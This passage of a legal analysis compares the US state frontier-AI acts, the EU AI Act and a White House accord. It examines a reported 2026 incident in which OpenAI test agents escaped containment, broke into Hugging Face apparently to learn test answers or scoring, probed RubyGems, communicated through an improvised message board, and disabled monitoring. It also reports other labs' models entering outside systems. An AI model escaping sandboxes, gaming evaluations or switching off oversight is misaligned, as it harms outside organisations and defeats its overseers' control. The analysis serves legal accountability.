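The American penalties resemble those in consumer statutes, but violations are counted differently. The Denver retail chain could owe up to $796 million because a court can count each rejected applicant as a separate violation. A developer that fails to send New York one report has probably committed one violation, however many people the report might have protected. A company with a turnover of 10 billion would have to commit about a hundred violations in New York before its fines matched the EU's maximum of 300 million. A first fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for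 any company large enough to owe it.

Consumer organisations may also be able to enforce Article 55. EU law lets approved organisations seek an injunction against a breach of the AI Act that "may harm" consumers as a group, and carelessness in developing dangerous models arguably qualifies. The developer would respond that the Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. This is a serious argument, and no court has ruled on it. If the consumer organisation won, a procedure designed for overcharging and faulty goods could be used to prevent a catastrophe.

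### Public safety as a third kind of law

The American acts have some features of consumer law. California put its act in the Business and Professions Code, and New York put RAISE in the General Business Law, which also contains the state's ban on deceptive practices. The acts forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) opens with ten findings, one of which mentions protecting consumers. These features make it easier to defend Bowen and Lölfing's decision to class California's act as consumer law, even though the act is about catastrophic risk.

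Most of the legislation's content is about public safety rather than consumer protection. Other findings in the New York bill cite protection of the public and risks to public safety, and the definition of catastrophic risk counts deaths whether or not the victims were customers. The reports on internal use are confidential, so customers can't use them to choose a product. California exempted them from its public records law, according to a digest of SB 53 that CalMatters reproduces. Illinois's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, compared his state's act to the safeguards that governments built for cars, electricity and air travel, the Daily Herald reports.

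The state acts and the AI Act are not rights laws either. The state acts don't give the public a right to safety that anyone could claim. The AI Act names fundamental rights as one interest among several, but Article 55 gives the people at risk no claim against the provider.

Public safety law describes all four better. It places duties on whoever runs a dangerous activity, protects anyone the activity might harm, and relies on officials to inspect it before an accident happens. The EU's Seveso rules, named after a 1976 chemical release in Italy, are an example. The operator of a site with large amounts of dangerous chemicals must write a policy for preventing major accidents, and inspectors check that the operator follows it. Elm has more in common with such a site than with a shop or an employer. Article 55 adds fundamental rights to what the operator must not endanger, which makes it a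 public safety provision with a rights element.

### What the classification changes in interpretation

Suppose Elm's revenue grows past $500 million, and it announces that it tests every model for knowledge of pathogens before its own staff use it. In fact, it tests only before release. RAISE prohibits "materially" false statements. If the act is consumer law, a court might ask whether the claim would affect a customer's choice, and a customer such as a laboratory that never uses the internal models may not care. If it is public safety law, the court would ask whether the claim could mislead officials about a danger, and it plainly could.

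The classification may also affect victims who sue for negligence. Many American courts treat breach of a safety statute as negligence, or as evidence of it, if the victim belongs to the group the statute protects. If the acts are read as consumer protection, Elm could argue that this group includes only its customers. None of the acts lets victims sue directly for a breach, but the New York and Illinois acts leave existing remedies in place, so a victim could still cite the breach in an ordinary negligence claim. New York also preserves a developer's right to blame someone else, such as the thief.

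A different Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would take that route away. As introduced in February 2026, it would free a developer from liability for critical harms if the developer published a safety protocol and a transparency report and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer could satisfy the publication requirement by agreeing to follow the EU's safety rules. Careless developers that met this requirement would escape liability, and Elm would have even less reason to spend its $10 million.

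In the EU, a public safety reading could make it harder for victims to get compensation. In *Peter Paul v Germany* (2004), people who had lost deposits in a failed bank blamed poor supervision by the authorities, but the CJEU held that the EU's banking directives gave depositors no right to compensation for it. If a court read Article 55 as protecting only the public in general, people injured in an outbreak might fail for a similar reason. A rights reading would give them a better argument that the duty was owed to them personally. It would also make it harder for a provider to concentrate on pathogens and cyberattacks while ignoring a model's usefulness for mass surveillance.

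### What it changes in a legal challenge

An American developer challenging one of these acts would probably start with the First Amendment. The consumer label helps the state here because, under *Zauderer v Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts are lenient towards rules that require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services. But a company can argue that its opinion on how a pandemic might start is neither factual nor uncontroversial. In 2024 a federal appeals court accepted a similar argument from Musk's company X against a California law requiring social networks to report how they handled categories such as hate speech.

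A reporting duty may be unconstitutional even if the reports are confidential. In another 2024 case, the same court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring online businesses to assess how their services might harm children, even though the assessments went only to the state.

If a court applied its strictest review, framing the duty as a public safety measure would help the state more, because few interests are as compelling as preventing mass death. The state would still have to show that the duty was no broader than necessary. A drafter can prepare for both arguments by requiring mainly factual disclosures. "The model answered 41 of 50 questions about making a virus" is easier to defend as a compulsory disclosure than "the remaining risk is acceptable".

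Whether RAISE counts as a consumer law could determine whether federal law overrides it. Hochul signed RAISE days after President Trump issued an order against state AI laws, according to the National Law Review, and Congress has since considered overriding some of them. If Congress overrode state laws on AI development but preserved consumer protection laws, New York would want to call RAISE a consumer law. A developer challenging the act would cite the bill's own findings on public safety to argue that it isn't one. Public safety is traditionally a state responsibility, which helps New York, but an act about biological weapons and cyberattacks can also look like a national security law, and national security is a federal responsibility.

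The EU has a related problem, because national security remains the responsibility of its member states and the AI Act relies mainly on the EU's power over the internal market. A challenge on this ground would probably fail. In 2019 the CJEU upheld stricter EU firearms rules that the Czech Republic had challenged, accepting that market legislation can pursue public safety.

### The White House accord

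The US federal government has instead relied on promises. On September 29, 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

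1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including biological, chemical and cyber risks. They should also keep models from accessing other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams and auditors.

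In some respects the companies promised more than the states require. California and New York do not require audits, and none of the three acts requires a board committee. The first layer also covers intrusions into other systems that cause far less than $1 billion in damage. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on dates in early December. They are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. The auditors should therefore start about a year before those required by Illinois, but they have no deadline for finishing.

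The accord has no fines or enforcement authority. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation with a vague reference to later laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei's description seems closer to the truth, because the accord doesn't bind companies that did not sign, such as Microsoft or Amazon, and a signatory can leave without breaking any law.

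A company also could not use it to satisfy the state acts, because the four layers include no duty to report incidents to the government. New York and Illinois may accept compliance with an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document only if its incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as their own.

Consumer law could still give the promises some force. The FTC has often treated broken privacy promises as deception, including companies' false claims to follow a voluntary agreement on transferring data from Europe. It could treat a false claim about safety audits the same way if the claim mattered to customers. Andrew Ferguson, who led the FTC when it cancelled the Rytr order, is a vice chair of the White House task force that agreed the dates, so someone in the administration knows how such a case works.

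The state acts offer a more direct route because they prohibit false statements about managing catastrophic risk, even if no customer relied on them. If a signatory announced that an outside auditor had approved its controls when the audit was unfinished, California's attorney general could seek up to $1 million. A company that missed the December deadline and said nothing would be much harder to pursue.

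## A worked case: the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Elm is imaginary, but in July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lost control of models it was still testing. It was measuring how well they could carry out cyberattacks when AI agents running on them got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face was not acting as OpenAI's customer, and nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack it. The European Commission is examining the case under the AI Act, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI under a consumer statute and public nuisance law.

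### The attack

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days and accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face believes the agents wanted the answers to the test. METR, an evaluation group that investigated the attack, thought they mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI was scoring them. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI announced the attack on July 21.

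According to City & State PA (2026), OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable" pre-release model. The known damage is well short of a catastrophe as the American frontier AI acts define one. But a stronger model that escaped in the same way could do far more harm, for instance by attacking a hospital.

### One report to the AI Office, and two that OpenAI did not file

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office under the AI Act, whose Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. OpenAI did not file a formal report on an earlier incident involving RubyGems, an online software registry.

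Independent security researchers made the RubyGems incident public on September 11, saying that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. On September 18, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quoted a Commission spokesperson confirming that the AI Office knew about the incident but had received no formal report. OpenAI had also not reported that its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised message board.

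On October 9 the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, announced that the AI Office had sent its first information requests to providers of the most advanced models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the requests cover security, outside evaluation and how model use is monitored. Virkkunen did not name the companies, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified them on October 14 as OpenAI and Anthropic. An Anthropic model had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

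A formal request puts more pressure on OpenAI, because the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one or gives a misleading answer. Fining OpenAI for the attack itself would be harder, because the Commission's power to impose fines began only on August 2. Article 55 already applied in July, but OpenAI would object to a retroactive penalty. If OpenAI still had not reported the attack after August 2, that continuing failure would be a safer basis for a fine.

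### Why a similar attack might not be reportable

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Act's definition of a serious incident supports their argument because it depends on the incident's consequences, which can include a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

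Suppose a developer's agents escape twice. The first time, they open a database of patients' medical records. That probably breaches data protection obligations, so the developer has to report it. The second time, they break into the same kind of server but find only published software. The developer's containment failed just as badly, but it may not have to report the second escape.

The Hugging Face attack resembles the first escape if the five datasets contained personal data. The RubyGems incident is closer to the second if OpenAI's account of it is right. A narrow reading of the duty would therefore explain why OpenAI reported only one of them.

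The AI Office could read the duty more broadly, since the definition includes harm an incident causes indirectly, and the Code of Practice sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. But Euractiv says the law is not entirely clear on how severe an incident must be. It would be hard to justify a large fine for misjudging a threshold the Commission has not explained. Clear guidance with examples would help more than another warning to take reporting seriously.

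### Does the Act cover a model that is not yet on the market?

According to Constantin, some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover such tests because it exempts research and testing before release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that developers use for research or prototyping before release. OpenAI's decision to file a report does not settle whether the Act applies, since a cautious company may report an incident without accepting that it had to.

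The Commission has several possible replies:

- The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. However, the Act's definition of such testing describes a developer that deliberately tests a system outside the laboratory, and OpenAI meant to keep its agents inside.
- Article 55 covers risks that come from a model's development, and a provider may have to notify the Commission about a model before its training ends. It would be odd to impose these duties and then ignore the model until its release.
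- A recital excuses a model used only for internal processes if those processes are not essential to a service for others and do not affect people's rights. Agents that open a stranger's personal data do affect that person's rights.
- GPT-5.6 Sol may already have been on the EU market, since City & State PA describes only the other model as pre-release. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat later versions built on the same main training run as one model, so removing a model's safeguards for a test would not turn it into a new, exempt one.

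The last reply is the strongest if the facts support it. For an entirely unreleased model, OpenAI has the better textual argument, because recitals can't override the Act's articles. But the AI Office can still ask how OpenAI protects the models it already sells, and may learn much from the answer about a test environment that released and unreleased models share.

### From investigation to lawsuit in California

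In August, Pennsylvania, Texas, Florida and twelve other states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, arguing that OpenAI may have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the states demanded that OpenAI preserve its records, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop the tests until it could show that they were safe. Such a letter is not legally binding. The announcement also describes the model as "released" by OpenAI. Whether it was released hardly matters to a consumer claim but could decide whether the AI Act applies.

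Bonta, whose state did not sign the letter, opened a formal investigation in September. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena his office served on September 30. Bonta was not satisfied with what OpenAI produced, which he says consisted of a little public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications.

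The California Attorney General sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on November 16. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance. Some claims depend on what OpenAI said about safety, and others on how it ran its tests.

### The claims about misleading statements

The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured customers and the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, but that it broke its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua.

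Under the Unfair Competition Law, Bonta has to show that the statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone or that anyone relied on them. A promise of constant oversight is easier to disprove than a claim that safeguards are "robust", which OpenAI could call an opinion. The gap between 27 and 80 incidents is strong evidence only if OpenAI gave the impression that the public list was complete.

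OpenAI may argue that people choose ChatGPT for what it does, not for how the company isolates its experiments. That may be true of many subscribers, but a company that lets OpenAI's agents into its own computers has good reason to care about both. OpenAI could also argue that its safety statements are part of a public debate, not advertising, but *Kasky v Nike* (2002) makes that difficult. Nike had answered critics of its suppliers' factories in press releases and letters, and California's Supreme Court held that such statements could be commercial speech, which is less protected from laws against deception.

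### The claims about danger to the public

The other claims would remain even if OpenAI had never described its safeguards. The complaint alleges that OpenAI removed protections from models it knew to be dangerous, then tested them in an environment with known weaknesses and without proper supervision. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), California Attorney General Bonta argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

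The Unfair Competition Law can cover this conduct because it forbids "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent" practices, and only a fraudulent practice requires a misleading statement. Bonta's office had already set out this reading for AI companies in the *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI*.

OpenAI has a good answer to part of this claim. A developer can't find out how dangerous a model is by testing only the version with safeguards, and Article 55 requires adversarial testing. Removing the safeguards was therefore not necessarily careless, and a court that banned the tests might leave OpenAI releasing models without knowing what they can do. Bonta has a better case if he concentrates on weak containment and poor monitoring.

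Public nuisance is the less certain theory. It covers unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, and in California the interference must also be substantial. A California appeals court accepted a broad version in 2017, when it held paint companies responsible for promoting lead paint for home use while knowing it was dangerous. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply nuisance law to the marketing of opioid painkillers. OpenAI's case is in one way closer to a traditional nuisance than either, because the danger came from its own operations and not from a product that other people had bought.

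OpenAI's best reply may be that each computer's owner has a private right not to be hacked, and that many private rights do not add up to a public one. Bonta answers that almost everyone depends on connected computers. He will also need to show that the danger continues, and the complaint cites later discoveries of similar attacks, including one on a foreign government database that held sensitive health information.

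### What California wants, and how OpenAI responds

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. He also asks for restitution, any profits from the violations, and a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted only 80 incidents as violations, the two defendants would owe about $400,000 in total penalties, but the total could be much larger if it also counted misleading statements. OpenAI may have earned little directly from a test, which would leave few profits to recover.

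The court order could therefore matter more than the money. According to *People v. Hyundai*, the California Attorney General's complaint against a carmaker in an unrelated case, the attorney general can ask a court to stop anyone who "proposes to engage" in unfair competition. The court could use the same power to set conditions for OpenAI's future tests, such as monitoring that the agents cannot switch off. That condition would address a problem reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI found in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

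OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single out one company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. These steps may persuade a judge to issue a narrower order. Other companies' failures may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but they would not excuse its own failures.

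No court has ruled on the claims. In a newsletter on November 22, Bonta repeated his accusation that OpenAI had put growth and speed ahead of safety, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint, so OpenAI's formal answer is not due before mid-December.

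### Private suits over the same danger

In late September, a public interest group sued OpenAI over the attack, as Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports. On November 12, four nonprofit organisations sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies under the Unfair Competition Law, seeking an injunction rather than money. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the July attack and later incidents, such as a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police.

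Unlike Bonta, the four nonprofits can sue under this law only if the practice cost them money or property, a condition that has applied to private parties since 2004. In *California Medical Association v Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this condition by showing that it had to divert staff time to counter the practice. The nonprofits will probably rely on that decision, but OpenAI could reply that they diverted no staff time because campaigning against AI risks is their normal work.

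Boone reports that at least eight other states are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT itself, alleging that it harms children and gives dangerous medical advice. Those are more conventional consumer cases because the people at risk were using the product.

### The six questions

| Question | EU: AI Act, Article 55 | California: Unfair Competition Law | California: public nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does the duty protect? | The public, including its health, safety and fundamental rights | Consumers and the wider public | A community or a considerable number of people |
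| Who owes it? | The provider of a model with systemic risk | Any business | Anyone who creates the nuisance or helps to create it |
| When does it begin? | Before harm; whether it begins before release is disputed | When a business makes a claim or starts a practice, or proposes to | When conduct substantially and unreasonably interferes with a public right |
| What counts as a breach? | Poor risk assessment, mitigation or security, or an unreported serious incident | A statement likely to deceive, or an unfair or unlawful practice | The interference itself |
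| Who can enforce it? | The Commission | The attorney general, some local prosecutors, and people who lost money or property | The attorney general and other authorised public bodies, and people with a special injury |
| What follows from a breach? | Orders and a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | An order to stop, penalties, restitution and surrender of profits | An order to remove the danger |

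The Commission would rely on a more specific duty, written for this kind of model, but it may first have to win an argument about timing. Bonta can apply two general laws to a test that took place before any sale, but neither mentions containment, so he has to persuade a judge that they require better containment.

### Changing one fact at a time

| Changed fact | AI Act | Claims about misleading statements | Claims about danger |
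|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI made no public promises about safety | Unaffected | Mostly fail | Survive |
| OpenAI never meant to sell the model | Probably does not apply to that model | Survive, but are weaker | Survive |
| The agents attacked no outsider | Security duties survive if the Act covers the model; the reporting duty probably does not | Survive | Much weaker |

If OpenAI had made no public promises, it would be in the position of Birch, the chatbot company that says nothing about safety. Its silence would also weaken Bonta's evidence on the remaining claims, because the complaint uses OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade, to argue that the attack was foreseeable.

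A developer of OpenAI's size can't stay silent in California, because SB 53, the state's frontier AI act, requires it to publish a safety framework and follow it. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. SB 53 bans misleading statements but exempts those that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, according to the California State Assembly analysis. The Unfair Competition Law has no general exception of that kind, which may be one reason Bonta chose it.

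Suppose OpenAI had built the model only to help its own researchers. A company normally becomes a provider under the AI Act by putting a model on the market, so most of the Commission's argument would depend on the recitals. The Commission could still argue that the model was essential to a service for others, for instance if the model wrote the code that runs ChatGPT. The GDPR might apply anyway if the agents collected personal data, because its application does not depend on whether a model is for sale.

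California's claims would change less. OpenAI's customers could still have relied on general promises about its testing, though a promise about a model used only internally might not have mattered to them. The claims about danger would hardly change, since a model can attack a stranger's computer even if no one can buy it. SB 53 would still require OpenAI to assess catastrophic risks from internal use.

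Suppose the agents had broken out of the test environment but never left OpenAI's own network. According to the complaint, agents did gain administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. If OpenAI had promised secure testing, that promise would be just as false, so the deception claim would survive. Nuisance would be much harder to prove, because the public would have faced a risk but no interference yet.

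The reporting duties would mostly disappear if the only damage were to a company's own test servers. That damage would probably not be serious enough for the AI Act. Under California's frontier AI act, only the category for models that deceive their developer might still apply. Agents that disabled monitoring during ordinary internal work might qualify if they did so through deception and the risk was high enough, but a simple escape might not. A legislature that wants to hear about such escapes would have to make the loss of control itself reportable. EU aviation law already requires pilots and airlines to report certain dangerous events even if nobody was hurt.
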